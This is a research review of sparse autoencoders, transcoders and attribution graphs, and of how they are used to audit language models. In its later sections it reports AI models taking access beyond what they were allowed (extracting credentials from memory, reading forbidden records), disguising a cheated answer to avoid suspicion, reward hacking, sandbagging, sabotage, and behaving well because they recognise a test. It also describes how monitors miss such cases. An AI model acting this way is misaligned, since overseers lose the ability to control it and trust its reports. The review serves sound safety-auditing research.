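SAE latents are hard to use as nodes in a circuit because a feedforward network with thousands of nonlinear neurons usually sits between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that circuits built from SAE latents become too large to handle, or fail to separate what happens on one input from what happens in general. They instead use transcoders, which take the input of a feedforward network and predict its output as a sum of a few latents. A transcoder therefore imitates the computation that an SAE would leave between its latents.

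Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to draw an "attribution graph" for a single prompt. They hold the model's attention fixed, meaning which earlier tokens it draws information from, along with the factors that rescale its activations. The direct effect of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. The effects on a target add up to its total input. If "Texas" receives 3 units from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 1 from an unexplained source, then "Dallas" supplies 60% of its input.

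### One role, many nodes

The clearest evidence of spreading comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Researchers had already worked out the circuit for this task by other means. Some of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, detect which name is repeated and where it appeared. Later heads, called name movers, use both signals to copy the other name.

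In one of these name movers, Makelov and colleagues found the two-valued position signal split over ten or more latents. To check whether a simpler description existed, they built a dictionary from labelled prompts. For each name and each position, they averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. They could then change the position by subtracting one vector and adding another. These edits, and similar ones for the name to be copied, gave the same prediction as a real change of prompt more than 80% of the time.

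The researchers could also edit the position using SAEs trained on the task, but they had to change more latents. With SAEs trained on general web text, they often had to change 32 or more to get a clear effect. A circuit drawn with those latents could need dozens of nodes for something that two vectors can represent. This shows that spreading happens in a real circuit, but not how fast it grows with width.

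Widening a dictionary also doesn't always supply a missing node. The same head receives information about both the name to be copied and the repeated name, and removing either one changes the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount. Across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties, the SAEs found latents for many of the names to be copied but few for the repeated names. The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the vectors for the names to be copied, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated names.

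Splitting may also hide connections. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate from the weights alone how strongly latent $i$ directs an attention head towards latent $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are the two decoder directions after multiplication by the head's query and key weights, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. A softmax turns each latent's scores into shares that sum to 1 across the dictionary. Liu and Deng call a latent a query specialist if its ten largest shares sum to more than 0.95 in at least one head.

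Suppose a latent with direction $\mathbf{x}$ is replaced by two latents with directions $\alpha\mathbf{x}$ and $(1-\alpha)\mathbf{x}$. The first one's score is then only $\alpha$ times the original. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a latent that scores 13 with one other latent and 0 with the rest has a largest share of

$$\frac{e^{13}}{e^{13} + 16{,}383} \approx 0.96$$

and passes. If two equal halves replace it, each scores 6.5 and has a largest share of about 0.04. Neither passes, although together they add the same vector to the model's activations. The test also gets harder in a wider dictionary without any splitting. Among 32,768 latents, a score of 13 gives a share of 0.93, which is too low.

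Liu and Deng argue for this effect but did not measure it. They offer it as one reason why fewer latents passed for Llama 3.1 8B (9.75%, in SAEs with 32,768 latents) than for Gemma 2 9B (53.82%, in SAEs with 16,384 latents). The two models differ in many other ways, and the study does not compare widths on a single model.

The derivation also omits a step in the paper's method that rescales every decoder direction before computing scores. Rescaling would turn $\alpha\mathbf{x}$ back into $\mathbf{x}$ and restore the full score. But some dilution would remain if the new latents pointed in different directions. For example, a latent at 45 degrees to $\mathbf{x}$ would score about 9.2 and have a share of 0.37 if its component perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$ had no effect on the head.

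The same risk arises whenever researchers drop weak nodes from a circuit. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a node only if it contributes more than 0.5% of the output being explained. Its nodes are neurons, but if the same rule were applied to latents, it would keep a latent that contributes 0.8% and drop both latents if that role were split between two contributing 0.4% each. Ameisen and colleagues instead keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the total influence. This rule can compensate for splitting by keeping more nodes, but each piece of a split role still ranks lower than the whole would.

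### What the latents leave out

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models make a verb agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the models' performance. Some were error nodes, each of which stands for the whole residual at one place in the model. An error node can carry a lot of information, but nobody can say what it means.

Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those of the attention and feedforward layers did less harm. *RelP* (2025), which uses a different method to find circuits, reports the same pattern. The latents alone were not enough for good performance, but they did matter. Marks and colleagues could eliminate the models' ability to do the task by removing only a few latents, even with every error node in place.

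An error node in an attribution graph influences other nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace a path back past it. Ameisen and colleagues still found useful mechanisms in many graphs, but not for a malware request written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Dictionaries tend to reconstruct unusual text badly, and people often use such text to try to get around a model's safeguards.

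Some gaps would remain at any width, because the graphs take the model's attention as given. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

### Do wider dictionaries give better graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph they can explain. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node.

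Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from latents or tokens and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.80 regardless of path length. Replacement is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 if every path has three steps, and 0.33 if every path has five.

They compared two kinds of transcoder on an 18-layer research model. A latent in a per-layer transcoder contributes to the output of one feedforward network, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of all the later ones. Each set of transcoders had 10 million latents, or about 590,000 per layer.

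| | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Most of the rise in the replacement score may come from shorter paths. If every node had the same share of error, the expected scores would be about 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, close to the reported ones. This check is rough because Ameisen and colleagues list the scores and path lengths beside example graphs for two different prompts.

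The shorter paths could be misleading. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, and the cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into latents in the first layer. If the model does strengthen the signal step by step, the cross-layer graph hides this. The two sets also differ in size, because a cross-layer latent needs a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, about nine on average in this model. When trained with the same amount of compute, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on some measures and about the same on others.

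The researchers also varied the width of the cross-layer transcoders, from 300,000 latents to 10 million. Both scores rose substantially, but the gains shrank as the dictionaries grew. Wider dictionaries also had lower reconstruction error and more interpretable latents. However, the wider dictionaries were trained for longer, so these improvements can't be attributed to width alone.

Two other results counted against the wider dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes with the word "during", and looked for a latent that was active on all twelve. They found none, and the latents seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

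They also changed the activations and compared the effects in the research model with those its transcoders predicted. The largest dictionaries predicted the direction of the effects slightly less accurately, and their errors in predicting the size were worse. So a wider dictionary can describe a model's activity better but predict the effects of interventions less accurately.

### Grouping latents by hand

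Ameisen and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping related latents into *supernodes*. In one example, the research model completes the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers treat them as one node because only the word's initial D matters on this prompt and all three promote the same later latents.

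To connect two groups of latents, analysts add up the effects of the source group's members, then take a weighted average over the target group's members. Adding the effects undoes the dilution that occurs when a wider dictionary splits a latent. If one latent supplies 30% of a target's input, and a wider dictionary replaces it with three that supply 10% each, the group of three still supplies 30%. Graphs from dictionaries of different widths could therefore agree after grouping, if the analysts group the right latents.

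Grouping latents doesn't produce canonical units, which would have to be complete, atomic and unique. The groups are incomplete because they don't explain the error nodes. They may not be atomic, because grouping can merge latents but can't divide them. A latent that combines "scientist" and "German" has to go into one group even if the circuit uses both parts. The groups also aren't unique, because they depend on the question being studied. Someone studying how the model represents technology might keep the three "digital" latents apart.

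The analyst therefore has to judge which latents belong together, which wouldn't be necessary with canonical units. In a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers' group for Jordan included latents for the name "Michael" and for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They acknowledge that grouping is subjective and probably loses information.

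Interventions can partly test these judgements. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Digital" and "Analytics" groups, each change weakened a later group that promotes "DA" as the start of the answer. But the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost certain to match the graph, because the graph is built from the same weights, so only the indirect effects are a real test. The researchers also chose the range of layers where each intervention had the largest effect, and a successful test of one grouping doesn't rule out another.

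### Can software do the grouping?

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names latents by rule and groups those with the same role and name. For example, a latent that is consistently most active on "Texas" goes into a group called "Texas". To test the groups, the method suppresses the latents for one place or thing and amplifies those for another. It compares the result with a control that intervenes on the graph's most influential latents, matched for total influence but chosen regardless of name. This control is useful because changing any set of influential latents is likely to change the answer.

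Arora and colleagues group nodes by what they do. They calculate which input tokens each node depends on and which outputs it promotes, then score each pair of nodes by the harmonic mean of their input similarity and output similarity. Two nodes with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, so nodes that depend on the same tokens but promote different outputs tend to end up in different groups.

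They tested this on questions about state capitals with Llama 3.1 8B. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. Group descriptions written by language models predicted the nodes' dependence on input tokens about as well as human descriptions did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and predicted the nodes' effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65).

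But Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, which is much like choosing a width. Allowing more groups can split "Texas" into several nodes again, and the data were little help in deciding where to stop. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means compact and well-separated groups, their method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives the task to a language model, GPT-5 mini. The model groups the 50 most influential latents first, assigns the rest in batches, and then refines the result. It is instructed to prefer specific labels to broad ones, to separate "say X" from "X", and to leave weakly related latents ungrouped. Different instructions could produce a different circuit from the same latents.

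Automated grouping improves on grouping by hand because it makes the judgement explicit and repeatable. Other researchers can rerun the method with different settings and see which conclusions change. But automation doesn't show that the resulting groups are units the model itself uses.

Using neurons as nodes would leave no width to choose, because the model fixes the number of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the neurons in a circuit still need to be grouped.

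### What to report and vary

No single width is best for circuit analysis. Researchers who plan to group their latents have some reason to prefer a wide dictionary, because they can merge split latents but can't interpret an error node. That preference is harder to justify if the extra latents are combinations of concepts, or if predictions about interventions get worse. It is then useful to compare the results with those from a narrower dictionary.

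The size of a published circuit also depends on how much the researchers removed. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got these results from the same transcoder:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A statement that "the circuit has 55 nodes" therefore means little without the threshold. A report on a circuit should give:

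- the type of dictionary, its width per layer and in total, its L0, and its training text
- the completeness and replacement scores for the prompts under study, before and after pruning
- the rule for removing nodes and the rule for grouping them, with a list of each group's members
- the layers and strengths of every intervention, including those that failed

Researchers should then vary the width, the random seed, the pruning threshold and the grouping. For the Dallas question, they could train transcoders at three widths and have people group the latents without seeing one another's results. If the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin appears every time, they could suppress the Texas group at each width and check that the model stops answering "Austin". They should also suppress an equally influential set of unrelated latents as a control. Replacing the Texas latents with California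 latents should make the model answer "Sacramento".

The compute needed for these checks depends on the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours. Researchers who don't have the compute to train several widths can still vary the pruning and the grouping, since neither requires new training.

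The Dallas circuit already has some support of this kind. Studies that used transcoder latents in two Anthropic models and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B all found that the model recalls the state first and then its capital. Because the models differed, this isn't a controlled comparison of units, and the researchers knew what answer to expect. But their agreement suggests that a broad account of a circuit can remain accurate even when the individual nodes change.

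## What can an audit establish without a complete list?

Auditors can support many useful claims about a model's features with much less than a complete list. Since 2025, Anthropic has used SAEs to check several of its models, and other researchers have tested how well auditors find problems planted in a model. How much these checks establish depends on what the auditors claim.

### Presence, activity and absence

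Auditors can claim that a model represents a concept such as deceiving a user (presence), that the concept was active while the model processed a particular transcript (activity), or that the model represents nothing dangerous (absence).

| Claim | What it requires | Effect of changing the width |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | One latent that passes tests | A latent that passed still counts, even if other dictionaries lack it |
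| Activity | The latents active on the transcript, and an account of the residual | The latents and the residual change, but the model's activations do not |
| Absence | A complete list | A wider dictionary may add a dangerous entry |

One good latent for X is enough to show that a model represents X, so the finding still holds if the dictionary's width changes. If a dictionary of 262,144 latents has a latent for X and one of 16,384 does not, the narrower dictionary is incomplete.

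A wider dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by chance. Suppose auditors look for a latent that is active on all of ten texts about X and none of ten others. A latent that responds to a random half of all texts has about a one in a million chance of passing, so among a million such latents, about one would pass by luck. Auditors therefore need to test the latent on fresh texts, then edit its direction and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

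For an activity claim, auditors can ignore every latent that is inactive on the transcript. They still have to account for latents that stay silent when their concept appears, and for the residual. Suppose they have found a direction $\mathbf{u}$ for X with a probe. The activation's component along that direction splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j) + \mathbf{u}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

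The left side depends only on the model and the probe, so it is the same for every dictionary. If it is 6 on some token, the "deception" latent might contribute 0, a "phishing email" latent 4, the bias and the other latents 0.5, and the residual 1.5. An auditor who watched only the "deception" latent would see nothing. A wider dictionary might move part of the 1.5 into a new latent, but the total would still be 6.

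A low total doesn't prove that X is missing, because a linear reading can miss a feature that is present. Evidence that X was active is therefore stronger than evidence that it was not. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative values. If each is independently present 1% of the time, a decoder that reads positive and negative values separately explains 99% of the variance in each feature, while the best linear decoder explains only half.

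Finding a single dangerous latent can disprove the claim that a model has no dangerous features. But an audit can't prove that claim if its list has any gap, however many searches find nothing. By the frequency rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet, such gaps are likely for rare concepts at any practical dictionary width.

### Representing a dangerous act and carrying it out

Auditors could not tell from even a complete list of features what a model will do, since a model needs some representation of deception just to recognise it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments in which representing a dangerous act made the model less likely to carry it out.

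In one session, an early version of the model lacked the credentials to sign a change to some code. It searched the computer for them and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the attempt. Researchers replayed the session while adding or subtracting that latent's direction. When they subtracted it, the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Adding it also made the model search less for credentials, but because it more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase in such a latent made the bad action more common and a larger increase made it less common.

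Anthropic suggests that these directions represent both the act and a negative judgement of it. If so, auditors can't tell from a latent's label whether more activity means more danger.

Harmless-sounding concepts can also contribute to harm. Anthropic's researchers steered the model with directions for emotions, derived from stories about people feeling them. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Few auditors would mark "relaxed" as dangerous on a list of features. The researchers also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during the later stages of training, so a verdict on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

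### Blind tests with planted problems

Researchers can test an audit by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how they are awarded (reward hacking), and to conceal this objective. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

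*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes audits of this kind as combining behavioural tests, analysis of data and SAE tools. The teams' success shows that people can sometimes uncover a hidden objective without a complete list of features. It doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise similar auditors with and without them.

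Unlike people, AI agents can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, one such agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools by giving them to an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the version in the ordinary way, and it usually had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

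With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote the openings of many texts, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. SAEs helped little overall.

They did help with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed active latents for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons, but with 56 models there were many comparisons to choose from. The agent's path from the latents to the right questions is better evidence that the SAE helped. Three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

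The SAE tool showed the agent only latents that were active on 50 general questions, so this result is limited evidence about dictionaries in general. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not affect which latents are active on those questions. One group of models gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and no tool that examined activations helped the agent find this.

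Relevant latents were not always enough to reveal a planted behaviour either. One such behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The SAE had a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a normal model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included normal models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and they limit their conclusion to *overt* sabotage. Even that conclusion is uncertain with so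 few models. If the chance of catching each saboteur were 37%, the auditors would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities, but the auditors tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

### What Anthropic has reported about its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and used it to compare a version from early in post-training with the final one. They gave both versions the same texts, including scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen.

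Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those whose activation rose most on the tempting scenarios. This suggested that the model had come to represent the scenarios as artificial, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. The final model misbehaved in none of 100 such scenarios, but its output mentioned a possible test in more than 80% of them.

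The researchers then suppressed directions related to testing and fiction, one at a time. Suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8% or 9% at most. Suppressing the directions of ten random latents never raised it. This is good evidence that the model behaved well partly because it represented the scenarios as tests. The scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, so the size of the effect may be different in other situations.

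No latents for deception or secrecy appeared among those that changed. Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight" and says they do not rule out strategic deception. The method could miss a deception latent that was already strong in the early version, because it would not show up as a change. It could also miss one that is rarely active, because it averages over tokens. A latent's average rises by only 0.001 if it newly reaches strength 10 on one token in 10,000, but by 0.01 if it gains 0.1 on every tenth token.

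For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE latents to monitor the model during training:

1. Researchers listed concepts in advance, including reward hacking, deception and distress, and found latents for them by comparing pairs of texts with and without each concept. They later added latents that they had noticed in individual transcripts.
2. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each latent's highest activity on each one.
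3. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction.
5. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. The latent drew attention to the transcript, which itself provided evidence of what the model had done. The number of flags is little evidence of how common misbehaviour is, because a top-1% threshold flags about 1% of transcripts even if they are all ordinary.

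Another case shows why finding no worrying latents is weaker evidence than finding some. Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway. It then submitted that answer but widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents for cheating were active once the answer had appeared, but no worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes their absence as a sign that the search was an accident. It may have been, but this inference assumes that the dictionary had a latent for intending to cheat and that the latent would have been active if the model had intended to.

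Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released before Mythos Preview, describes SAE latents as "practical tools for investigating model behavior." Anthropic also reports that its analyses of Claude Mythos 5's internals indicate that the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive.

Behaviour can still outweigh this kind of evidence. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

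### What could replace the universal claim?

Researchers disagree about what to aim for while no dictionary is complete.

Some researchers still want to understand models fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, gives two main reasons. Researchers may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is scheming, just as a programmer may need a debugger to see what a program is doing. Future models may also be very different from today's, so researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

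On this view, the universal claim remains the long-term goal. In the meantime, researchers would make complete claims about small pieces of behaviour by showing that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for each one. The essay cites progress on such circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the original circuit for the task where a sentence mentions two names had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the researchers found these circuits in new models trained to have sparse connections, so the work did not explain an existing model. The essay also acknowledges that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

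A reader replied to the essay that full understanding is unattainable. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. This is the same completeness problem, and finding better circuits one at a time does not solve it.

Another reader defends the ambitious approach because simpler tools may stop working once developers train models against them. If a developer penalises a model whenever a deception latent is active, the model may learn to deceive without activating it. A developer who understood the cause of the deception could correct the cause instead. Anthropic says it fixed some training problems that its monitoring of Mythos Preview exposed, but never used the latents' activity as a direct training signal.

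Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from full reverse engineering. It had already made SAE research a lower priority after probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, proposes judging methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. One example is finding an objective that other researchers have hidden in a model. Auditors would then rely on evidence that a method works on problems like the one they are worried about, instead of on the universal claim.

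The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It says it progressed more slowly than it could have because it judged SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, without knowing what error would be low enough. It still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. For a concept researchers can already name, it recommends collecting examples and starting with simple methods. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) points to the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. According to the team, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

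A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives without them.

Leask and colleagues keep SAEs but give up on finding one correct dictionary. They advise trying several widths for each task, which supports limited claims such as "this latent detects phishing requests at two of the three widths we tried". *Reference Feature Atlases* also uses latents without treating them as a complete inventory. It compares a panel of models, links a difference in their behaviour to particular latents, and tests the link by intervening on those latents. This comparison can identify how one model differs from the others, but it might miss a danger that all of them share.

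A different response is to look for better units. Parameter decomposition, which *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* calls a promising alternative, splits a model's weights into components instead of splitting its activations into latents. If the components add up exactly to the weights, they cover the whole model, and an auditor could hope to check every one. This might also cover tendencies that are spread across the weights and have no feature of their own. But researchers would still have to show that people can interpret the components and that a different split would not change the audit's verdict.

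Subspaces could also serve as units, because SAEs trained with different seeds find much the same subspace even when they divide it differently. An auditor might claim that a behaviour doesn't depend on a certain subspace, and test the claim by removing that subspace. But the shared subspace in GPT-2 is so large that removing it would probably disrupt much else.

Auditors can also have a model describe activations in words, as in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anthropic developed this method because the outputs of tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves". It gives auditors a readable account of one moment in one transcript, so it supports activity claims and doesn't produce a list of features to complete. The descriptions can contain invented details. When Anthropic used a tool of this kind on Mythos Preview, it relied mainly on concepts that came up consistently,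 especially across several tokens.

### What an audit report should disclose

To judge a claim about a dictionary, readers need to know how researchers built the dictionary. In the passages that introduce the SAEs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the approximate layer but not the width or L0. One latent in the Sonnet 4.5 system card is numbered 1,016,802, which suggests that the dictionary had at least about a million entries.

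A fuller disclosure might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Layers and widths | Layer 20 of 40, with 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents |
| L0 | 80 at every width |
| Seeds | Three per width; 70% of latents reappeared in both other runs |
| Training text | 8 billion tokens, half from the web and half from conversations with the model |
| Size of the residual | 15% of variance on web text, 28% on the audited transcripts |
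| Effect of the residual | Prediction loss rises by 3% on web text and 9% on the audited transcripts when the reconstruction replaces the activations |
| Concepts searched for and found | Flattery, at all three widths; phishing, at the two larger ones |
| Concepts searched for but not found | Hiding a result from developers; 300 test texts, no suitable latent at any width, although a probe detected the concept in 90% of them |

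The residual figures should cover the audited transcripts as well as ordinary text. In this example, the residual is almost twice as large on the transcripts as on web text, so an average over web text would understate it. Readers also need to know how the residual affects the model's predictions, since a small part of an activation can have a large influence.

The report should include the list of concepts not found, because it shows where the dictionary has gaps. In the last row, the probe's success shows that the dictionary is at fault. If the probe had failed too, the result would be inconclusive, since the model might represent the concept in a form that neither tool can detect. The report should also describe the test texts and the rule for accepting a latent, so that other researchers can repeat the search.

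An audit that monitors transcripts should also report how often its monitor misses known cases. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of the cases in a test set and then finds none in 3,000 randomly sampled transcripts. With 95% confidence, cases it can catch occur in fewer than about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, of transcripts. Dividing by 0.6 to allow for the cases it misses gives a limit of about 0.17% for all cases. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore have up to about 1,700 cases a day.

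Even this limit holds only if the sample resembles real use and the hidden cases are as easy to catch as the test cases. It also can't rule out misbehavior too rare to appear in the sample. Anthropic tested whether its models could deliberately act this rarely by telling them to take a particular action in 1% of 4,000 runs. Mythos Preview never took the action when it had to devise its own way of choosing at random. When the prompt suggested a method, it took the action in 18 runs (0.45%).
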